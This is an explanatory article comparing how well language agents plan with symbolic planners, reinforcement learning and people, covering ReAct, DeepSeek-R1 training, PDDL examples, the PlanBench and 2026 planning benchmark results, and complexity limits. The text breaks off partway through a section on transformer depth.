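# How well language agents plan and strategise, compared with people, reinforcement-learning systems and symbolic planners

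## Language agents and the planners they are compared with

A language agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, decides what to do next. The model reads a description of a situation, usually writes out some reasoning, and chooses an action. Other software carries out the action and reports the result, and the model chooses again. Such agents write computer code, shop on mock websites, tidy simulated kitchens and play board games. All of these tasks take planning, which artificial intelligence researchers studied long before language models existed. *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for stricter testing in the field, traces the subject back to the 1960s.

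To judge how well language agents plan, researchers can compare them with people, symbolic planners, and systems that have learned a single game or task by reinforcement learning. Symbolic planners search a formal description of a problem for a sequence of actions that solves it. Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a numerical reward.

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning*, Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues (2025) define a planning problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a function T that gives the state each action leads to from a given state, a starting state, and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that leads from the starting state s₀ to a goal state sₙ, where sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at each step.

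Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) illustrate the idea with a delivery in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. In a slightly altered version of their example, a truck and a package are both in Paris and the package has to get to London. Loading the package, driving to London and unloading it is a valid plan. Driving to London before loading is not, because the package is still in Paris. Loading and unloading the package before driving is also invalid, because each step can be carried out but the package never leaves Paris. Loading it, then driving to London, back to Paris and to London again before unloading is valid but wasteful. Satisficing planning accepts such a plan, whereas optimal planning requires a shortest or cheapest one.

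An agent needs strategy when the outcome also depends on other players. Suppose a second haulier wants the same package and has a truck on the way to the depot. The result of "drive" now depends on what the rival does, so a fixed list of actions is no longer enough. The first haulier needs a way of choosing an action in whatever situation comes up, and a guess at how the rival chooses. The same is true of players in chess, poker and wage negotiations.

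### Inside a language agent

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, put the construction in one line: an agent is a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the model's input, extracts commands from its output, runs them and keeps track of the state of the task.

When such an agent is given the truck problem, the harness first sends the model an observation, a text stating that the truck and package are in Paris, that the package must go to London, and which commands exist. The model then writes a reasoning trace, which is whatever text a model writes between receiving a task and giving its answer or action. Here the trace might be a few sentences, for instance that the package must be aboard before the truck leaves. After the trace, the model writes the action, a command to load the package.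 The harness runs the command in the simulator, adds the result (the package is now in the truck) to the record, and sends the whole record back for the next cycle. The model retains nothing between calls, so it loses any fact that drops out of the record.

An agent can write a full plan in the first cycle and then work through it, or it can decide one step at a time. Much of the research evidence instead measures how well a language model plans on its own. Corrêa and colleagues, for example, asked each model for a complete plan in a single attempt, without tools or feedback from a simulator. An agent that sees the result of each step has chances to correct its mistakes, but it also has more opportunities to make them.

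Writing out reasoning began as a prompting technique, a way of wording the model's input. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples in the prompt, each showing the intermediate steps that lead to the answer. The model imitated the format on the new question without any retraining. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B reached the best accuracy then recorded on a set of school-level mathematics word problems.

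With chain-of-thought prompting, a model reasons without looking anything up, so if it misremembers a fact in the second step, the remaining steps build on the error. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model alternate between reasoning and acting. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, made up of all observations and actions so far. It draws its next action aₜ from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which assigns a probability to each available action. *ReAct* also counts writing any piece of text as an action. Writing text lengthens the context for the next choice without changing the environment or returning an observation. Agent harnesses still use much the same loop of reasoning, acting and observing, known as the ReAct loop.

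In a text-based household game, a version of the ReAct agent that could not write thoughts kept issuing impossible commands about a pepper shaker, although it had inspected the sink basin and found none there. The version with thoughts could note that an object was missing and revise its plan. Results were more mixed on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 transcripts by hand and found that invented facts caused 56% of failures under chain-of-thought prompting and none under ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% under chain-of-thought prompting. A common error was for the agent to keep repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

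Yao and colleagues also reported that ReAct, with one or two examples in the prompt, beat systems trained on 1,000 to 100,000 instances of the task. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher in the household game and 10 points higher in a web shop. The comparison was with systems from 2022, and the source of the gain is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes it to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the task to be solved, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, disrupted performance. If that is right, the loop is a convenient way to run an agent but not the source of its planning ability.

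### How reasoning models are trained

Reasoning models move the habit of thinking at length from the prompt into the training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published one recipe in detail. The Chinese company started from an ordinary language model and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program can check. For each question the model wrote 16 responses, with the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. A response earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping to the format. The algorithm then scored each response against the others in its group:

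Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and all 16 keep to the format, each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, no response scores higher than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

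DeepSeek-AI ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, producing about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Without being shown how, the model increasingly went back over its own steps and tried alternatives.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore began with several thousand examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly reduced performance. It then trained the model on a selection of the model's own outputs and other material, about 800,000 examples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last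 round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The accuracy reward depends only on the final answer, so a right answer gets the same reward whether the reasoning before it was muddled or sound. The recipe does not reward traces for accurately describing how the model reached its answer, and researchers still disagree about how accurately they do.

### Symbolic planners, and the truck again

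A symbolic planner takes a formal description of the available actions, the starting state and the goal, and returns a sequence of actions. The usual notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998), in *Pddl*, introduced for a planning competition so that researchers could test their planners on common problems. A description has two parts. The domain lists the kinds of facts and the actions; the problem lists the objects, the facts true at the start and the goal. The whole Paris–London delivery fits in a few lines:

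```
(define (domain delivery)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types truck package city)
  (:predicates (truck-at ?t - truck ?c - city)
               (package-at ?p - package ?c - city)
               (aboard ?p - package ?t - truck)
               (road ?a - city ?b - city))
  (:action load
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?c) (package-at ?p ?c))
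    :effect (and (aboard ?p ?t) (not (package-at ?p ?c))))
  (:action unload
    :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?c) (aboard ?p ?t))
    :effect (and (package-at ?p ?c) (not (aboard ?p ?t))))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?t - truck ?a - city ?b - city)
    :precondition (and (truck-at ?t ?a) (road ?a ?b))
    :effect (and (truck-at ?t ?b) (not (truck-at ?t ?a)))))

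(define (problem paris-london)
  (:domain delivery)
  (:objects t1 - truck p1 - package paris london - city)
  (:init (truck-at t1 paris) (package-at p1 paris)
         (road paris london) (road london paris))
  (:goal (package-at p1 london)))
```

A state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. Loading, for example, requires the truck and package to be in the same city. It adds the fact that the package is aboard and deletes the fact that it is at the depot. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) defines the result of applying an action o to a state S as (S ∪ add(o)) \ del(o) if S contains all the preconditions, and as undefined otherwise.

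A symbolic planner does not use the everyday meanings of the names in a problem. *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide to the notation, explains that a predicate gets its meaning only from the starting state and from what the actions do to it. If a random string replaces "drive" throughout, a symbolic planner returns the same plan, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about trucks and roads from its training text.

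With one truck, one package and two cities there are six possible states, and a planner could try them all, but this isn't possible for larger problems. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes a delivery task with two parcels, three cars, a truck and seven locations, which has 11,616 combinations of positions. Describing the same task with 35 separate true-or-false facts gives about 34 billion combinations. Nearly all of these are impossible, for example because a parcel is in two places at once. Helmert's planner, Fast Downward, first translates the facts into variables such as "the location of car 1", which rules out many of the impossible combinations.

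The planner then needs a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal, so that it can search promising states first. FF, Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, gets its estimate by solving an easier problem in which actions never delete anything, so a truck that drives from Paris to London is then in both cities. At the start of the delivery, the easier problem takes three actions, so the estimate is 3. Loading the truck lowers the estimate to 2. The only other possible move, driving off empty, leaves it at 3, although the true distance is now 4 because the truck has to drive back, load, drive to London again and unload. The planner therefore loads, then drives (estimate 1), then unloads (estimate 0). A program can compute this estimate quickly for any problem in the notation, and the planner's author doesn't have to add any information about trucks.

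A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists. FF's fast search is not complete, because it can enter a state from which the goal cannot be reached. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that when the fast search fails, the planner starts again with a slower, complete search.

Both guarantees depend on conditions. Soundness guarantees that a plan will work only if the description of the problem is accurate. If the description omits a tunnel closure, for example, the planner may return a route that can't be driven. Completeness assumes unlimited time and memory. Corrêa and colleagues gave each of their three planners 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and none solved every task.

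A language model guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. An external checker can supply soundness by rejecting invalid plans, and Corrêa and colleagues use one to test the older claim that language models cannot plan. Completeness is harder to add. Katz and colleagues point out that when few of the possible plans are valid, the number of attempts needed before one passes can become extremely large.

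### Systems that learn one task

Task-specific reinforcement learning starts without any plan and usually without a search. The system acts, receives a reward, and gradually learns one or both of two things. A policy says which action to take in each state, generally as a set of probabilities. A value function says how much reward to expect from each state onward. A common way of learning the value V(s) is to correct it after every step:

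V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, α the size of the correction, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If the truck earns 1 for delivering the package and γ is 0.9, then once the system has learned to choose well, the loaded truck in London has a value of 1, the loaded truck in Paris 0.9, and the starting state 0.81. The empty truck in London, with the package still in Paris, has a value of 0.73. These values can guide the choice of action as FF's heuristic does, and slightly better, because they distinguish the starting state from the state after the pointless drive, while FF's estimate was 3 for both. But FF derives its estimate from the description in a moment, while the learner needs many trips to learn values that hold only for this delivery.

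In a game, the learner also needs an opponent. In self-play, the program plays against itself or earlier versions of itself, and the final result supplies the reward. The opponent improves along with the learner, and no human games are needed. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go this way. It combines self-play with tree search, which works through possible moves, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. The tree is far too large to search completely, so the policy selects the moves worth examining, and the value function scores the positions at the ends of the branches without playing them out. The search usually finds a better move than the policy alone would have chosen. Training then adjusts the policy towards the search's choice and the value function towards the actual result of the game. The updated policy and value function guide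 the next round of search.

Games with hidden cards need further machinery, because a player does not know which position the game is in.

Reasoning models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so they differ from AlphaZero in breadth rather than in whether they learn from rewards. DeepSeek-AI rewarded its model for answers in mathematics, programming and logic, but people also use it for deliveries, card games and travel bookings, which it may never have been rewarded for in training. AlphaZero's chess network has practised only chess, over millions of games, and cannot plan a delivery, so a language agent that plays it at chess is being compared with a specialist.

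### The four side by side

The remaining comparison is with people, who plan without a formal description or a dedicated training run. Helmert argues that a person facing his parcel problem would work from the top down. She would see at once that the parcel bound for the other city must travel by truck, then decide the order of loadings and unloadings, and leave the cars' routes for later. This account is plausible and inspired the design of his planner, but he offers it as an argument, not as a finding about human subjects.

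| | What it needs as input | What it guarantees | What a decision costs | What record of its planning it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language agent | A description in ordinary language or in code; a harness to carry out its actions | Nothing by itself; an external checker can reject invalid plans | One call to a large model, often with thousands of tokens of reasoning | A readable reasoning trace, of uncertain accuracy |
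| Symbolic planner | A complete formal description of actions, start and goal | Valid plans if sound, a plan whenever one exists if complete, both relative to the description | Often seconds on one processor core for a whole plan; hard problems can exhaust time or memory | A plan that anyone can replay and check step by step |
| Task-specific reinforcement learning | A simulator or game, a reward, and a long training run | Nothing in general; strength shows in play | Little for the policy alone, more with tree search; training carries most of the cost | Move probabilities, value estimates and a search tree, without explanations |
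| Person | Instructions, plus general experience | Nothing | Seconds to hours of attention | Notes and spoken explanations, where somebody collects them |

Symbolic planners need far fewer computing resources than language models. Corrêa and colleagues ran their planners on a single processor core and report that the planners typically finish within seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. However, a person has to write the PDDL for a planner, while a language model will accept a description in plain English. Writing the PDDL takes a few minutes for the truck problem but could take far longer for a hospital's surgery schedule.

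There is disagreement about how to judge an agent when its task has no formal description. Katz and colleagues respond to the view that strict validity is the wrong test when goals shift and nobody can list the possible actions, because it penalises systems that people find useful in practice. They argue that such tasks fall outside planning in the standard sense until somebody turns them into a well-defined problem with checkable solutions. That seems right for any claim that a language model plans better than a symbolic planner, since the two can be compared only on a problem both can attempt. It is less helpful for judging an agent asked to organise a good conference, because a symbolic planner cannot take on that request and the agent can be compared only with people.

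## Machine-checked tests against symbolic planners

When a task has a formal description, a language model and a symbolic planner can attempt the same problem, and a program can mark both by the same rule. Researchers give the model a problem in PDDL, or use templates to translate it into English first, and ask for a complete plan. Software then extracts the plan, converts any English back into PDDL and passes the result to a validator, usually VAL, the plan checker of the International Planning Competition.

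VAL works through the plan one action at a time, rejects it if an action is impossible, and checks whether the final state meets the goal. A plan with 200 correct steps and one impossible step fails, with no partial credit. Any valid plan passes, even if it is very different from the one a symbolic planner would find.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from Blocksworld, a domain in which a single hand moves blocks one at a time between stacks and a table. A red block stands on a blue one, and a yellow block stands on an orange one. The goal is to have the orange block on the red one. The shortest plan takes four actions: lift the yellow block off the orange one, put it down, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the red one. The plan from OpenAI's GPT-4 took six actions because it also unnecessarily moved the red block from the blue one to the table,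 but it passed because it was valid.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

PlanBench, from a group that includes Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, was designed so that models could not pass it by recall alone. A model that produces a plausible wedding plan may only be repeating advice from its training text, and people tend to forgive gaps in such a plan. Every PlanBench prompt specifies the permitted actions, and a program checks the answer. The best-known part of the benchmark is a set of 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and take 2 to 16 steps to solve.

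GPT-4 solved 34% of the planning problems after seeing one worked example. It correctly predicted the result of a given sequence of actions 32% of the time, and correctly judged whether a finished plan was valid 59% of the time. One of the easier tests showed GPT-4 a solved problem, then gave it the same problem with the goal facts listed in a different order. GPT-4 failed 23% of the time, even though it could have copied the answer.

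In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 generated valid plans for 14% of problems in Logistics, a domain of trucks, planes and packages, and for about 12% on average across all the domains, including disguised ones. Giving it an example that tracked the state after every action barely helped in Blocksworld, where it scored 36%. GPT-4 also did worse when problems were written in PDDL than in English. An earlier 2023 version of the paper, under the same title, reports that 50 people each attempted one Blocksworld problem, with a bonus for a valid plan, and most succeeded.

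The group's most influential test, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same structure as Blocksworld but replaces the names of its actions, objects and facts with misleading words or random strings. The table shows how many of 600 problems were solved with no worked example in the prompt.

| | Blocksworld | Disguised with misleading words | Disguised with random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
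| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |
| Fast Downward | 600 | 600 | 600 |

The results suggest that GPT-4 relied on familiar words and had no general method for ordering actions. One possible objection is that misleading names would slow people down too, and the 50 participants worked only with ordinary blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) largely answer this objection. They told GPT-4 in the prompt how to translate the disguised terms back into ordinary ones, but it still solved only 10% of the problems. A model that could translate and then plan should have solved roughly a third, GPT-4's usual rate with ordinary terms.

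### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview broke this pattern within a week of its release in September 2024. As the table shows, it solved nearly all the ordinary problems and more than half of those with misleading words. It also solved 37% of the random-string problems, on which earlier models had scored at or near zero. The names in those problems were newly generated, so the model could not have seen them in training.

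The improvement was mostly limited to small problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview on 110 more Blocksworld problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and solutions of at least 20 steps, and it solved 24% of them. They also took 100 small problems and added a condition that made the goal impossible. The model correctly labelled 27 as unsolvable, gave a full but necessarily wrong plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the other 19. With random names, it also labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

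*Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a follow-up by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), found similarly mixed results in other domains. The model solved 94% of Logistics problems and 52% of disguised ones. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle on a grid, it solved 7 of 55 problems. Having only one attempt was part of the difficulty, because the model's score on the 110 larger Blocksworld problems rose to 98% when a checker reported its errors and it tried again.

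Both papers compare speed and cost. The reasoning model averaged 40 seconds per Blocksworld problem and cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost and took 0.265 seconds according to the first paper and 0.12 according to the second. The reasoning model was therefore between 150 and 340 times slower than the planner, which solved every problem.

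*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, July 2025) tested nine models on 93 problems from old planning competitions and compared them with Fast Downward under a limit of ten minutes per problem. Fast Downward solved 91. The best two models, o1 and the reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 59 each.

These averages combine very different results. Both models solved every problem in the blocks and elevator domains. In Tidybot, where a robot clears up a house and objects block one another, no model solved more than one of the 19 problems. In Barman, where a robot mixes drinks with a limited number of glasses and hands, o1 solved 4 of 14 and Claude solved 1. Claude's Barman plans were about as long as Fast Downward's, at 100 steps, but on average only the first 21 steps could be carried out. Goebel and Zips suspect that the models may have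 met the elevator domain in training. This is hard to rule out because the problems have been public since 2000.

Even a perfect model could barely have beaten Fast Downward, which missed only two problems. A test of whether language models have overtaken planners needs problems that are hard for the planners too.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues built such a test from eight domains in the 2023 competition. They generated 45 new tasks in each domain, with sizes drawn from the same ranges as the competition's. Blocksworld tasks go up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's main set. The planners were LAMA, a common baseline in this research, and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. Goebel and Zips had run Fast Downward with a 2011 configuration of LAMA. LAMA solved only 57% of the new tasks, even with three times as long to work on each, so another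 planner could score higher.

Each model received the PDDL files and had one attempt, without tools. VAL checked the result. The study also included a disguised version of each task, with every name replaced by a random string. In the table, the second number in each model's column is for the disguised version. The planners have only one number because the disguise makes no difference to them.

| 45 tasks each | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
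|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 27 / 14 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 10 / 0 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 38 / 34 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
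| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 16 / 9 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| **Total of 360** | **204** | **227** | **234** | **157 / 93** | **205 / 152** | **245 / 231** |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed all three planners, and GPT-5 matched LAMA. OpenAI's models improved quickly. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 ordinary tasks and no disguised ones, and GPT-5 solved 205 ordinary tasks and 152 disguised ones. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (2026) cites the study under its earlier title, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. A 2026 revision added Gemini 3.1 Pro and the claim that a model has overtaken the planners.

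The models do best in domains where a plan repeats one pattern, such as Spanner and Childsnack. In Spanner, an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. In Childsnack, it makes and serves sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies. A solver that has found the pattern can handle a larger task by repeating it more often. The planners still lead in Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles share sampling and photography, and in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. They also lead in Miconic, an elevator domain, because they solve every task.

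GPT-5's longest valid plan has 1,729 steps and comes from Miconic. A model that got each step right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would complete a plan that long only about 18% of the time. But Miconic requires very little foresight. Passengers can be fetched and delivered one by one in about four actions each, so even 470 passengers need fewer than 1,900 actions. The plan is therefore better evidence that GPT-5 can keep track of many steps very reliably than that it can solve difficult search problems.

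Other papers have overstated the study's results on plan length. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that frontier models solved Blocksworld tasks of up to 477 blocks in over 1,194 steps. In the original study, the largest task had 477 blocks, and 1,194 steps was the length of the longest Blocksworld plan found by the planner LAMA.

### What the disguised tasks add

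When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer than the 245 it had solved before. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer. The models still do better with familiar names, but these drops are far smaller than GPT-4's, whose performance collapsed on much smaller problems.

Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning traces for the disguised tasks, sometimes up to the limit of 65,536 tokens. Corrêa and colleagues read these traces and found that the model often identified the original domain, for example by inferring that a grid with objects to push must be Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

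Gemini lost seven tasks in total across the four domains it recognised and seven across the four it did not. This is evidence against recognition as the explanation for its good scores, which should then have held up only in the recognised domains. A model may draw on a familiar solution without naming the domain in its trace, but it would still be hard to explain the 134 tasks solved in the unrecognised domains by recall of the domains' names.

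### How far the headline holds

Gemini leads Scorpion Maidu by 11 tasks, but that lead depends on the mix of domains. Scorpion Maidu would lead by 211 tasks to 201 without Childsnack, where Gemini is 21 ahead, and by 204 to 200 without Spanner, where Gemini is 15 ahead. Without Rovers, Gemini's lead would grow to 26. The eight domains are a reasonable sample of what planning researchers study, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much each should count.

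Chance may also account for some of the gap, because each model had one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks when random strings replaced the ordinary names, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved four more Blocksworld tasks. Random strings add no information, so these differences probably come from variation between runs, and they are not small compared with a lead of 11.

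Each planner was run separately. Running all three on every task would solve at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain, and would take at most 90 minutes of one processor core per task. The same sum for all the models in the study is 247. Raising the limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB would presumably help the planners a little, but the number of states to search grows so fast with the size of the task that ten times the memory may let them solve only slightly larger problems.

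The prompt includes two solved examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics, and a checklist of four requirements: the plan must copy the format of the examples, appear between tags, use only actions that exist in the domain, and contain only possible actions, with the goal holding at the end. The checklist is not unfair help, because it gives no advice on how to solve the tasks and a planner has the same rules built in. The examples could matter more, because Logistics is close to Transport, though Transport is not one of the domains where Gemini leads. Corrêa and colleagues took the prompt from an earlier paper and used it throughout, so their results don't show how the scores would change with other examples.

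Corrêa and colleagues raise a more serious objection themselves, which is that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, though they give no measured figure. For anyone who already has a PDDL description, a planner is the sensible first choice, and a model is worth trying on the tasks the planner fails to solve.

The models also still can't guarantee correct answers. VAL partly makes up for this by rejecting invalid plans, but it can't confirm that a task is impossible. Scorpion Maidu and Gemini 3.1 Pro earn points in this test only for plans, so the test doesn't show whether newer models are better at recognising unsolvable problems than o1, which identified 27 out of 100.

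On these domains and within these limits, the best model of early 2026 solved about as many tasks as the best general-purpose planners, a large change from 2023. This rough parity applies to valid plans of any length. Corrêa and colleagues say that planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be as short as possible.

### Responses and newer tests

The planning researchers Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) write in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* that models now come close to planners on well-known domains, but that they do so by exploiting knowledge of the world. As evidence, they cite the PlanBench studies, where performance collapses when the names are disguised. The latest model in those studies is o1, and Gemini's loss of 14 tasks with disguised names is too small to call a collapse.

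Their own experiment reverses the planning problem. A model receives some of the actions an agent has taken and must identify which of several goals the agent is pursuing. The experiment compares the model with a symbolic method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a given goal must include. This method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that appear among the observed actions.

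With all the actions visible, the landmark method's answer included the true goal 99% of the time and GPT-5.4's 79%. With a tenth of them visible, the two were close (45% and 47%), but GPT-5.4 named 4.6 goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. So GPT-5.4 made less use of additional evidence than the landmark method's simple count did. This isn't true of every language model, since GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from the same company, reached 97% with all the actions visible.

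Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, suggest that models can improve at one part of planning and hardly at all at another. They gave open models from three families 1,040 questions, divided evenly among eight kinds of planning task. Some questions ask which actions are possible now, or what state follows from an action. Others ask whether a fact could ever become true, or which facts every plan must pass through. They then fitted statistical models of the kind that examiners use to estimate pupils' ability from their answers. The best compromise between fit and simplicity gave every model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and every question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

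P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90% chance on the first part of a question and 20% on the second has an 18% chance overall.

The first ability, which covers single steps, improved with model size and longer reasoning, but the second, which covers what is reachable at all, stayed almost flat. Letting models keep files of visited states and dead ends did not improve overall accuracy for seven of the eight that could use them. These results would fit o1's trouble with impossible goals, and may help explain how a model can score well on Corrêa and colleagues' tasks without being good at questions about which states can be reached. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then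 built the goal from scratch, which always works and requires no thought about what is reachable.

The largest model had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, so the flat line may not continue in frontier models. The version with two abilities also fits only slightly better than the version with one, predicting 86.1% of held-out answers correctly compared with 84.7%.

*MindTopo* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than any model in Corrêa and colleagues' study, on problems about how things connect, enclose or separate one another. Astra had the highest averages of the models tested, with 60% on reasoning questions and 50% on planning questions. On the easy level it scored 82% in planning, while people scored almost 100%. These puzzles are very different from delivery and elevator problems, so the scores cannot confirm or refute the parity with planners,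 but they show that a strong current model can fall well short of people on unusual planning problems.

### Outside a validator's reach

VAL needs a complete formal description of the problem. In the tests above, the model also receives a complete and accurate description, so it never has to find out what is possible. In most jobs, finding this out is part of planning. A haulier might not know whether the depot is open, for example, and would have to phone first or leave with a backup route in mind.

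Each action in these domains also has a guaranteed outcome. If the truck can drive to London, it arrives. If the truck might break down, a fixed list of actions is no longer a full answer, and a validator has to calculate the probability of success instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Opponents cause a similar difficulty. In chess, a validator can confirm that a move is legal but not that it is good.

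In these tests, the model only writes a plan, while an agent carries its plan out and sees what happens. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) argues that, given a sufficient budget, acting should never be harder than planning in advance, because an agent can always read the task, write a full plan and then execute it. By that argument, one-attempt scores are a lower limit for a well-built agent. The argument holds only if the agent has a complete description to plan from and does not start acting too early. In Sokoban, for example, a single careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

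## Theoretical limits and the experiments that test them

The scores in the previous section cover particular models and tasks. Theorists have made the broader claim that some planning is too hard for language models, or even for any program, and several experiments have tried to find where the limit lies.

### How hard planning is for any program

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in general, a textbook result in complexity theory from the 1990s. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. A complete problem is among the hardest in its class, so a fast general method for planning would also give a fast method for every other problem in PSPACE. Few researchers expect such a method to exist, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

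Even the shortest plan can be much longer than the description of the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes are stacked on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move to that peg, the other n − 1 have to be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, which works out as 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575. But a simple rule gives the right move at every point, so the solution is long but not difficult to find.

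A planner can easily find a valid Blocksworld plan by moving blocks to the table and then building the required towers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did. If the planner leaves correct towers alone, this method moves each misplaced block at most twice. Each of those blocks must move at least once, so the plan is never more than twice as long as necessary. Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard, as Lawsen (2025) notes in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Nobody knows a fast general method for NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles. Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan becomes difficult when blocks obstruct one another in a circle, because the planner must choose which block to set aside and one choice affects the next.

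These results apply equally to symbolic planners, people and language models. They describe the worst case as problems grow, so they don't rule out solving any particular problem. Fast Downward, for example, solved each problem in PlanBench's main set in a fraction of a second. But unless the experts are badly wrong, no model will find the shortest plan for every Blocksworld problem while writing only a modest amount of text per block.

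### What written steps add

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. This limits how many dependent operations it can perform before it outputs a token. Suppose someone swaps five numbered cups a thousand times, two at a time, and asks for the final order. Each swap acts on the result of the one before, but the network has far fewer than a thousand layers.

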